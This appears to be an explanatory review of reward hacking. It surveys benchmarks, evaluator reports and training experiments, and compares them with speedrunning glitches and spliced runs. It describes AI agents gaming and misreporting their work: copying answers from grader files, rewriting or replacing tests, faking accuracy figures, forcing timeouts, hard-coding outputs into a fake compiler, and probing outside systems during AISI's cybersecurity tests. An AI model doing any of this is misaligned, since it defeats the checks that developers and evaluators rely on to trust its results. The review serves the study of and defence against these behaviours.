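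METR came across these hacks while measuring what models could do. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, set out to count them. The benchmark's main tasks form four families, each with six steps:

- cleaning data and using it to train a simple model
- finding the cause of a fault in a service's logs
- making a program run faster
- rebuilding a dataset from scattered files

There are also 12 types of short task, such as checking email addresses, for cheaper tests.

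Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each had a command line, Python and access to files, but no internet connection, and got one 15-minute attempt per task. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Every task could be solved honestly. Thaman didn't plant any loopholes, but followed the common practice of keeping grading scripts and related data where the agent can read them.

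The system logged every command and every file the agent read or changed. Fixed rules then sorted suspicious actions into six categories. A separate grader outside the sandbox recalculated the correct answer, so a run could count as both correct and a hack.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Asked to find certain ID numbers in a 50 MB log, o3 copied them from an index file meant for the grader. |
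| Sequence manipulation | DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped training a model, made up its accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. |
| Tampering | Asked to speed up a program, an agent changed the speed test to run fewer repetitions and added time to the original program's result. |
| Proxy gaming | Asked to analyse 2.3 GB of customer-support data, an agent submitted one vague entry, which was enough to pass the format check. |
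| Special-casing | Asked to sort documents by type, an agent wrote a program that recognized only the five filenames in the visible tests. |
| Denial of evaluation | An agent added such long delays that the test timed out, and the grader recorded "incomplete" instead of a low score. |

The first two examples are real runs. Thaman reconstructed the other four from patterns that recurred across runs.

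Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the hacks, leakage 24%, tampering 19%, and the other three categories together about 26%. One chart caption lists tampering as the second most common, which conflicts with leakage's 24%. The ranking may also depend on how Thaman handled runs that fell into several categories. The benchmark assigns each of these runs a main category by a fixed order of priority, with tampering first and leakage fourth. If the percentages count only main categories, they understate leakage.

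The overall rate of hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The second-highest rate was 11.8%, for o3. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three wrongly flagged, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed hacks. The detection rules could still miss a new kind of hack.

The lowest rates are hard to reconcile with the sample size. Ten examples of each family, with six steps each, would give 60 results, so a single hack would produce a rate of 1.7%. Yet Thaman reports rates as low as 0.3% for one model in one family. The broad gap between the highest and lowest rates is more informative than the exact figures.

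Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, with each task using the output of the previous one. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately at three and four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The average rate at five was 8.1%, compared with 2.3% for chains of the short tasks.

The jump may have more to do with the fifth step than with the length of the chain. An agent can check most of its own work in the first four steps, but from the fifth step on, the grader uses hidden data or measurements, so the agent can't tell whether an honest answer will pass. The sample is also small. The 13 models each attempted five chains of each length, or 65 chains per length, so 8.1% is about five hacks.

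Most of the hacks relied on gaps that simple precautions could close. Thaman moved the grader out of the agents' reach and made its format checks stricter, removed stray files, randomized file names and checked each step. Together, these changes cut the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant drop in the number of tasks completed correctly. Protecting the grader was the most effective single change, cutting the rate by 41.5% on its own.

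### Passing the check without learning the rule

Protecting the grader doesn't help if the grader accepts the wrong kind of answer. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with logic puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of some trains, along with the direction each one travels, and has to write a rule that explains the directions. The simplest example has two trains:

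- Train 0 has a red car and goes east.
- Train 1 has a blue car and goes west.

The intended answer is a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can also write "train 0 goes east", which explains nothing. A checker that only compares the predicted directions with the correct ones accepts both answers.

To tell them apart, the researchers give every train and car a new name but leave the colours and other features unchanged. For instance, train 0 becomes t1. The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the answer "train 0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming is a shortcut.

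Some shortcuts were harder to recognize. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, that a train goes east if it has any car on a list. But the list named individual cars, and each car belonged to a particular train, so the rule in effect listed the eastbound trains.

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. The number of shortcuts varied enormously:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
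| GPT-5 Nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 |
| Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3 7B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Ministral and others | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training that reinforces answers that pass an automatic check. No model trained without it took a shortcut, although the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. But this training doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since the two Olmo 3 models had it and took none. The totals also mostly reflect one small model, GPT-5 Nano, which took nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts.

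A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles, one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renamed puzzles. With the ordinary checker, the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, after which only the score on the originals kept rising. When training ended at about 500 steps, the gap was around 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained on renamed puzzles never developed a gap.

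The renaming test also has a loophole. It leaves colours and other features unchanged, so a model could still pass with a list that describes each eastbound train by its exact combination of features.

### Which kinds recur across datasets?

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking, with 92,761 entries in all, to test how well language models can detect it. They sorted the hacks into six categories of their own. Eight of the datasets contain free-form answers or records of agents at work, and these show which kinds of hack turn up repeatedly:

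| Category | Datasets (of 8) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gaming | 7 | Building the expected answers into a program that should calculate them |
| Output style gaming | 3 | Filling a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words |
| Environment exploitation | 3 | Changing a time limit instead of fixing slow code |
| Deception | 2 | Reading the answer to a word game from a file, then inventing plausible guesses |
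| Reward tampering | 1 | Replacing the checking function with one that always passes |

The sixth category, sycophancy, means agreeing with users to please them, and appears only in multiple-choice datasets.

Evaluation gaming ranks first partly because the category is so broad. It covers built-in answers, copied answer keys, altered tests and manipulated timings, which would fall into several categories in Thaman's benchmark. Built-in answers appear in four of the datasets and copied answer keys in three. Reward tampering looks rare partly because Quan and colleagues often count changing a test as evaluation gaming, though they label it reward tampering in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which a model can rewrite the test file.

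In five of the seven datasets that contain evaluation gaming, researchers had prompted the models to hack. CheatBench, a collection of agent records, contains only unprompted behaviour, and METR's MALT contains both kinds. The table is therefore good evidence that models can perform these hacks in many settings, but it doesn't show how often they do so without being prompted.

Some kinds of hack may also be harder to detect. The four strongest detectors that Quan and colleagues tested on all the main sources correctly classified 98–100% of the reward-tampering examples, but only 54–72% of the environment-exploitation examples. The figures for environment exploitation are rough because the category had at most 43 examples. If the difference is real, other collections that rely on automatic detection will tend to miss environment exploitation.

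### What have evaluators found since?

Some hacks reported in 2026 took more work than copying a nearby file. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the grader's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

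The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes several other cases. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. The software company Cursor had a model review Claude Opus 4.8 Max's work on SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful fixes as the result of finding a known solution instead of working one out.

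The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where agents have to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters and are not allowed to attack any other system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking other systems and probing the test software for the answer.

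In one case, researchers had set up a task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside website to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed, but it set off a security alert.

Anyone who looks for hacks only in a model's written reasoning will miss some. In Thaman's benchmark, among models that show their reasoning, 72% of hacks came with an explicit justification there. AISI often found no discussion of the cheating at all. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

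### How much search did the hacks take?

METR's 2025 work includes the clearest evidence of a hack on the first attempt. The researchers asked o3 to speed up the training of a language model and recorded whether its first response contained a plan to hack. The first response contained such a plan in 80% of 20 runs, according to the results that Rogero reproduces.

Asking the model not to cheat made no difference. Asking it to use only methods the designer probably intended raised the hacking rate to 95%, though that is only three more runs and could be chance. In a small replication published by the training organization BlueDot, o3 hacked in all ten runs.

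Other studies say much less about search:

| Kind of hack | Evidence about the search needed |
|---|---|
| Changing or bypassing the scoring code | METR saw plans in o3's first response on one task. Thaman gives no step counts for tampering. |
| Copying an answer from a nearby file | o3 took two tool calls in Thaman's log task, compared with about eight for an honest solution. |
| Skipping steps, exploiting a format check, fitting visible tests or forcing a timeout | All happened within a single 15-minute run, but Thaman doesn't report how many steps they took. |
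| Listing answers instead of finding a rule | In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the gap appeared about halfway through training. |
| Extracting hidden tests through submissions | GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions, but METR doesn't report how many. |
| Finding and decoding an answer key online | Claude Opus 4.6 needed several stages, but Rogero gives no step count. |
| Attacking or probing systems outside the task | AISI found that models often tried several methods, but doesn't say how many attempts each took. |
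| Style gaming, deception and sycophancy | Quan and colleagues report no search cost. |

Another case suggests that models can learn style gaming in training. OpenAI trained a model with a reward for a "nerdy" personality, and the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them more often, and its answers then helped train later models, which did the same. Rogero, who retells OpenAI's account, doesn't say how much training this took.

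A model that hacks a task on its first attempt may have needed a lot of search to learn how, because it could have practised on similar tasks in training. METR thinks this probably explains the hacking it saw in o3, since its own tests didn't reward the model for a high score. Similarly, a speedrunner can use a trick learned from a video without repeating the work it took to discover.

Any estimate of the effort a machine needs to find a hack should therefore include its training, which outsiders can rarely see. The experiment by Helff and colleagues is an exception. Each training run took about 48 hours on 64 processors, so the gap in average scores appeared after roughly a day. The model may have found its first shortcut much earlier, because such a gap appears only once shortcuts have become fairly common.

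## Do stronger models and longer runs find deeper loopholes?

Stronger models and longer runs find some loopholes that weaker models and shorter runs miss, but those loopholes often take no more steps to exploit. For an AI system, "more search" can mean more training, more attempts or steps on one task, or a more capable model that needs fewer attempts because it already knows more. A more capable model can exploit a loophole less often because it can do the task without it.

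### Sudden shifts as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this question. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They also measured a true reward that the agents never received. To vary capability, they changed the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

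Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a lower true reward, and in four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, for example, an AI-controlled car had to join a busy highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the car on the ramp was stuck.

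Parking a car is simple, so the larger networks' loophole wasn't deeper in the sense of having more steps. Pan and colleagues also don't report when each network first tried parking, so the smaller ones may have tried it without settling on it.

More capability wasn't always harmful. When the researchers rewarded *Riverraid* agents for surviving without shooting, agents with larger networks flew better and their true score also rose. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without playing.

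### Long coding tasks

Language-model agents can spend hours on one task, testing and revising their work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when visible tests guide that work. Its 30 tasks range from writing a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to writing an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The agent can see tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as the written instructions say real users will. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the share of hidden tests, the gap is

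$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}.$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size, but the largest gaps grew with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The relationship is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

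Much of this gap comes from failures that most people wouldn't call hacking. In the most common one, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this wasn't deliberate, and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The trend with task size is therefore better evidence that visible tests become a poorer guide as programs grow than that agents find more elaborate loopholes.

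One exploit was elaborate, though. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results, and built a 2,900-line table that recognized each test program and returned the saved result. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

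Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, selected the fake because it had the higher visible score. The exploit took several steps and came after a genuine attempt, as we would expect of a deeper loophole. But each step was ordinary programming, so the agent probably didn't have to find the combination by chance.

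The effect of search strategy depended on the agent. One strategy, AIDE, explores several branches and builds on the most promising one. Another, Autoresearch, repeatedly improves one program and keeps the best version so far. Codex's gap was largest with Autoresearch, while the gap for OpenCode, an open-source agent, was largest with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was 43–48 points with every strategy.

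Extra steps didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. An earlier version of the study shows this more clearly, on 43 tasks in which agents had to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the code alone, while the hidden score measured it as part of a full training program. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. But longer runs can produce more hacking without producing deeper hacks. The researchers' examples of exploits include making the code work only for a few sizes of input, which can take a single edit.

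Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but larger networks often did worse in Pan and colleagues' simulations. This may be because cheating could score higher than honest work only in the simulations. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes every visible test, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In the traffic simulation, parking the car scored higher on the flawed reward than merging honestly, so better optimization favored parking. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, as in *SpecBench*, a correct solution gets full marks, and GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

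### An early loophole can end the search

More training may also fail to reach deeper loopholes because the agent settles for the first one it finds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* with their text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid puzzles. One puzzle, Boat Race, resembles *CoastRunners* but is simpler. The agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow instead.

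Four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly before training and showed no sign of exploiting the reward. After training, all four stepped back and forth. The two largest earned a reward of about 22, but their hidden score for progress around the track ended near zero.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and scored about 24. Using the loophole therefore scored no higher than honest play, but the trained models found it first and never tried a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, because a model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward and rarely tries anything else. Adding randomness, a longer memory of past moves or prompts that encouraged exploration did not change the outcome.

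In another puzzle, a shortcut carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present, and using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, which is the same gap of about 15. The larger model's training stopped early because of cost.

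The tests on untrained models are weaker evidence of hacking, because the prompts didn't state the goal. GPT-5 Mini also got stuck going back and forth in Boat Race, but it may not have known it should complete laps. Telling one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

Models can also settle on a hack without further training if they can see their earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games and kept the earlier games in their context. Three models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first used an available hack. After that, they almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this setting.

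### When in training does each hack appear?

In the most useful experiments, researchers plant a known loophole and record when the model starts to exploit it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using scores from another language model. In each run, they added a secret bonus for one feature, such as a blessing phrase or praise for the answer itself. They counted the hack as starting once the bonus was clearly inflating the scores and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

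| Rewarded feature | Task | Training step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | Health questions | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| A fixed format | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing phrases | Following instructions | Never | |
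| A fixed format | Health questions | Never | |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so training for quality probably held it back at first. Within each task, the hacks appeared in order of their odds ratios, though there are only three per task.

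All of these hacks involve a single feature, yet the slowest took seven times as long to appear as the fastest, so the number of steps in a hack can't explain the difference. Difficulty mattered more after a hack appeared. When asked directly, the model produced the fixed format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format hack spread unusually slowly.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how the frequency of a behavior before it is rewarded affects training. The company trained a small Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and in each run secretly rewarded the use of one word.

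| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" was very rare at first, but it was in 47.7% of stories when training ended at step 100. This measures how long a hack takes to spread, not how long it takes to find. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps from the start, so the model found the word almost at once and most of the training went into making it common.

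In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of a model's answers were hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point. Sampling more answers per problem could make it come sooner, probably because rare hacks then had more chances to appear and earn reward. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator to find problem orders that delayed it by 96.6% on average. These results are compatible with Prime Intellect's, because Prime Intellect kept the training setup fixed and changed only the word.

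Both groups found signs that hacking spreads more easily when honest work earns little. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show this most clearly. They let two small models rewrite the tests that scored their code, without suggesting that they do so. Training then went through three phases:

1. From the first step, many answers tried to rewrite the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that the models' own code failed.
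2. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with commands that only printed a message, so any code passed.

The pattern recurred in all five repeats with each model. When given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards training, both models went back to hacking sooner.

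The first success here came later than the first attempt, as with many speedrunning glitches. The version that worked was also simpler than the one that failed, so a late hack can be shallow.

A model can also learn about a loophole before it regularly exploits it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes that tested whether a model had learned what a flawed reward would accept. On average, the probe score passed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before hacks made up a quarter of the model's answers.

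### What do models know before the search begins?

Some models that learn to hack in one setting also hack in another. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B learned to overwrite the checker for an arithmetic puzzle. This training raised its rate of hacking on ordinary programming problems from 3% to 17%. There it used a different trick, writing the answers to visible tests into its code, so it had apparently learned a general tendency to exploit scores. Thaman found a similar effect of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked far more than its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had not been through the same reinforcement learning.

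EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry hacking from one problem to another, which is hard to reconcile with the *Countdown-Code* result. The two groups used different tasks and training, so the model family alone probably doesn't determine whether hacking spreads.

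Other researchers supply the knowledge themselves. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) described the testing system to models in the prompt or in documents used for earlier training. This is a sensible way to study how hacking grows, but it can't show how long a model would take to find the loophole unaided.

### A flaw that survived two years of review

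The best evidence that a capable model can find a deep flaw comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is authentic, built to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

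Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

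The model found a real attack, but an Anthropic researcher had asked it to look for one, so this was research and not a reward hack.

The model began with an extensive review of published work, which had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, but nobody had established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Two copies of the model considered the idea. One rejected it too soon, but the other made it work. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) argues that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Human reviewers had the same tools, so the flaw may have lasted partly because few people had worked through them all.

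The 60 hours and the two years aren't directly comparable, because reviewers didn't work on HAWK full time and several copies of the model ran at the same time. Some of the persistence also came from people. In a related project on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, the model at first responded that no improvement was possible. It found one only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas.

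### Do loopholes with more steps come later?

The clearest support for this expectation comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which learned to surf on boxes only after hundreds of millions of games and several earlier discoveries. Those agents started training with no knowledge of boxes or ramps. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about software and tests, so they can combine several familiar steps without being rewarded for each one. The fake compiler and the HAWK attack both seem to have arisen this way, though the HAWK attack still took a long and expensive search.

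For language models, the number of steps in a hack therefore looks like a poor guide to when it will appear. How often the model already produces the behaviour and how much reward it can get without hacking seem to matter more. A hack with many steps could still appear late if the model rarely combines them, but none of these experiments compared hacks that differed only in the number of conditions they required.

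Such a comparison would take little compute with Prime Intellect's design. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of stories, independently of each other. With 128 stories per step, a story containing a given one of them would typically appear in the first step or so, and a reward for that word could start reinforcing it then. Only one story in 10,000 would contain both words, so a reward that required both would have nothing to reinforce for about 78 steps on average. The same experiment would show how much prior knowledge shortens that delay if the model could learn about the pair from its prompt or earlier training.

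## Where do the human and machine records agree, and where do they differ?

Speedrunners, trial-and-error learners and language models all seem to find repeatable ways of collecting points or items early. They differ most over memory faults and tampering with scores. Players took decades to exploit one fault in how *Super Mario Bros.* handles memory, whereas a language model found a similar fault in *NetHack* within hours. Language models also interfere with the programs that score them, which speedrunners treat as cheating.

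The table gives one example of each kind. "Quickly" means, for players, within about a year of a game's release; for a trial-and-error learner, early in training; and for a language model, within one run or a few hours. "Not documented" means there is no clear case, or no record of how much search was needed to find the loophole.

| Kind of loophole | Speedrunners | Trial-and-error learners | Language-model agents |
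|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable score or resource loops | Found quickly: MissingNo. in *Pokémon* | Probably found quickly: the lagoon in *CoastRunners* | Probably found quickly: the single arrow in Boat Race |
| Gaps in boundaries | Found quickly: the horse glitch in *Twilight Princess HD* | Found after long search: box surfing in hide-and-seek | Found quickly: the grader's index file in Thaman's log task |
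| Errors of timing and leftover state | Found after long search: the *San Andreas* script jump | Not documented: the cause of the *Q\*bert* bug is unknown | Found quickly: the answer left in the memory of METR's grader |
| Numeric and memory corruption | Found after long search: code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* | Not documented: the tic-tac-toe program only exhausted its opponents' memory | Found quickly, on request: the *NetHack* crash |
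| Interference with the scorer | Found quickly, but banned: spliced videos | Not documented: a robot claw fooled its judges after an unknown amount of training | Found quickly: o3's replacement scoring function |

One example can't represent a whole class. Barrier Skip also exploits a boundary, but it took players years to find. MissingNo. gives players extra items and also depends on leftover state, and players found it in less than a year.

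### Where do the records agree?

A loop gives a reward on every pass, so a player or learner that finds one by chance has an immediate reason to repeat it. The two "probably" marks are based mainly on this reasoning, because OpenAI didn't report how long its *CoastRunners* agent trained and the Boat Race models had settled on their loop by the end of training.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar cases. In a 2021 *NetHack* competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of trying to complete the game. In a test based on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, agents earned reward for damaging enemies or their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

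Speedrunners have less use for loops because they compete on time. In *Super Mario 64*, players can collect unlimited coins by destroying Bowser's fire, according to Forward and colleagues. But collecting coins takes time, so a runner gains nothing unless the route requires them.

All three groups also get past boundaries, but of different kinds. A player might get through a gate, while a language-model agent might open files meant only for the grader. In Thaman's log task, o3 found the answers after simply listing the contents of a folder. Box surfing took much longer, but it is a less close parallel because the fault was in how the agents moved, not in the walls they got over.

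### Who finds faults in numbers and memory?

Much of the difference between the human and machine records seems to come from what each searcher can see. Players had to exploit the memory fault in *Super Mario Bros.* by arranging enemies on the screen, and many of the steps had no visible effect. GPT-5.6 could read *NetHack*'s code, and rez0 had asked it to look for bugs.

A trial-and-error learner usually has no access to the code and is unlikely to persist with a strategy that doesn't raise its score. Some *Super Mario 64* players use parallel universes in categories that limit button presses, and Forward and colleagues report that a runner would need 12 hours to build up enough speed to reach one. A learner rewarded only for progress through the level would get no reward during that buildup.

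The two records also differ in the source of the flaws. Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, although they accept that the line is blurry. Developers fix reward flaws by changing what they reward, and environment flaws by fixing bugs or adding constraints. Speedrunning glitches are nearly all flaws in the environment. Players choose to compete on time, and they can change the rules if they dislike how someone achieves a fast run. Machine learners exploit both kinds of flaw and can't negotiate how they are scored.

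### Gwern's account of the hacker mindset

Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* groups speedrunning with hacking, lockpicking and burglary. Most people see a system as the objects it appears to contain, but a hacker looks for the parts underneath and asks what else they could do. A burglar may notice that the wall beside a locked door is only plasterboard. Similarly, a game's walls and speed limits are values in memory, and a player may be able to change them by overloading that memory.

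Gwern argues that expertise can make such discoveries harder, because an expert has more assumptions to set aside. Evolutionary AI has no such assumptions. It performs badly at first because it can't use people's simplified picture of a system, but it also can't rely on that picture too much, so in the long run it finds surprising inputs and reward hacks.

The trial-and-error cases fit this argument fairly well, especially box surfing, which took hundreds of millions of games. The experts who thought code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* was impossible fit it too, but they later succeeded because they knew the code so well. Language models are harder to fit. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing about software, yet they readily rewrite tests, so learning what a test is for evidently doesn't stop a model from treating it as a file it can edit.

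In *How to walk through walls*, Karlsson uses Gwern's idea to explain how a director made the action film *El Mariachi* for $7,000. Karlsson dates Gwern's essay to 2012, though the current version cites work from as late as 2020.

Other writers make narrower comparisons. Forward and colleagues liken speedrunners' techniques to offensive cybersecurity, the search for ways to break into systems, but note that the two communities remain separate. Fujinuma and colleagues treat speedrunning as a test of AI, and cite the *Super Mario Bros.* glitch found after 40 years as the kind of discovery they want agents to make.

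### Is a spliced video like a hacked grader?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into two types. In reward gaming, an agent exploits a mistake in what the reward counts as good, as the *CoastRunners* agent did. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that calculates the reward, as o3 did when it replaced a scoring function. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) calls tampering an advanced form of specification gaming. Tampering may be more serious, but it doesn't necessarily take more search. On one of METR's tasks, o3 usually planned a hack in its first response.

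Speedrunners can rarely tamper with the scoring through play, because runs are scored outside the game, usually by volunteer moderators using a video and an agreed timing method. The rules allow players to manipulate a clock inside the game, as in the zero-second race against Koopa the Quick, but not to deceive the people who time the run. The nearest human counterpart to tampering is therefore doctored evidence.

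*Born to Run* (Brewer, 2017) studied how speedrunners define and detect cheating, drawing on interviews with six runners, three of them moderators, and an analysis of 45 forum threads. The runners generally accepted glitches but rejected splicing, or joining video from different attempts and presenting it as one run. Cheats hide the joins in loading screens or moments of silence, so moderators look for jumps in the picture and sometimes inspect the sound wave. One runner described a cruder attempt, in which someone sped up the third-place video from a *Spyro 2* category by 20% and submitted it in another.

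Brewer's interviewees said cheating was rare, but they could only know about the cases someone had caught. One recalled that a *Super Mario 64* record of 15 minutes 31 seconds was spliced. The 15:22 run that beat it in August 2013 was also spliced, which the community took a year or two to discover. An older run of about 18 minutes in an online archive turned out to be spliced too. Six interviews and forum threads mostly from one site can't establish how often people cheat, so the study is better evidence of how communities check runs.

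#### The *Diablo* record

The best-documented case is a run of the dungeon game *Diablo*. In 2009 Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo, submitted a time of 3 minutes 12 seconds to the website Speed Demos Archive. The run was in a segmented category, which lets a player record a single playthrough in separate pieces. According to Cecil's *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*, the site's reviewers mostly discussed video quality and raised no concerns about cheating.

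In 2024 Cecil and others began using the run as a guide for a tool-assisted one and noticed inconsistencies. *Diablo* generates its 16 dungeon levels from the date and time the player starts a new game. The team searched every possible starting value, including dates the game can't normally use, and found none that produced the levels in the video. The levels they could identify came from at least 13 different games, all started between 22 and 24 December 2008.

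Other evidence suggested that someone had altered the game as well as the video:

- The monsters on level 9 matched only games started in 2056 or 2074, which the unmodified game doesn't allow.
- The final fight matched the team's reconstruction only when they raised the fireball's damage from 38–91 points to 78–129, the range for a character 14 levels higher.
- At least 1.7 seconds of play were missing from a visit to a shop, which shortened the measured time.

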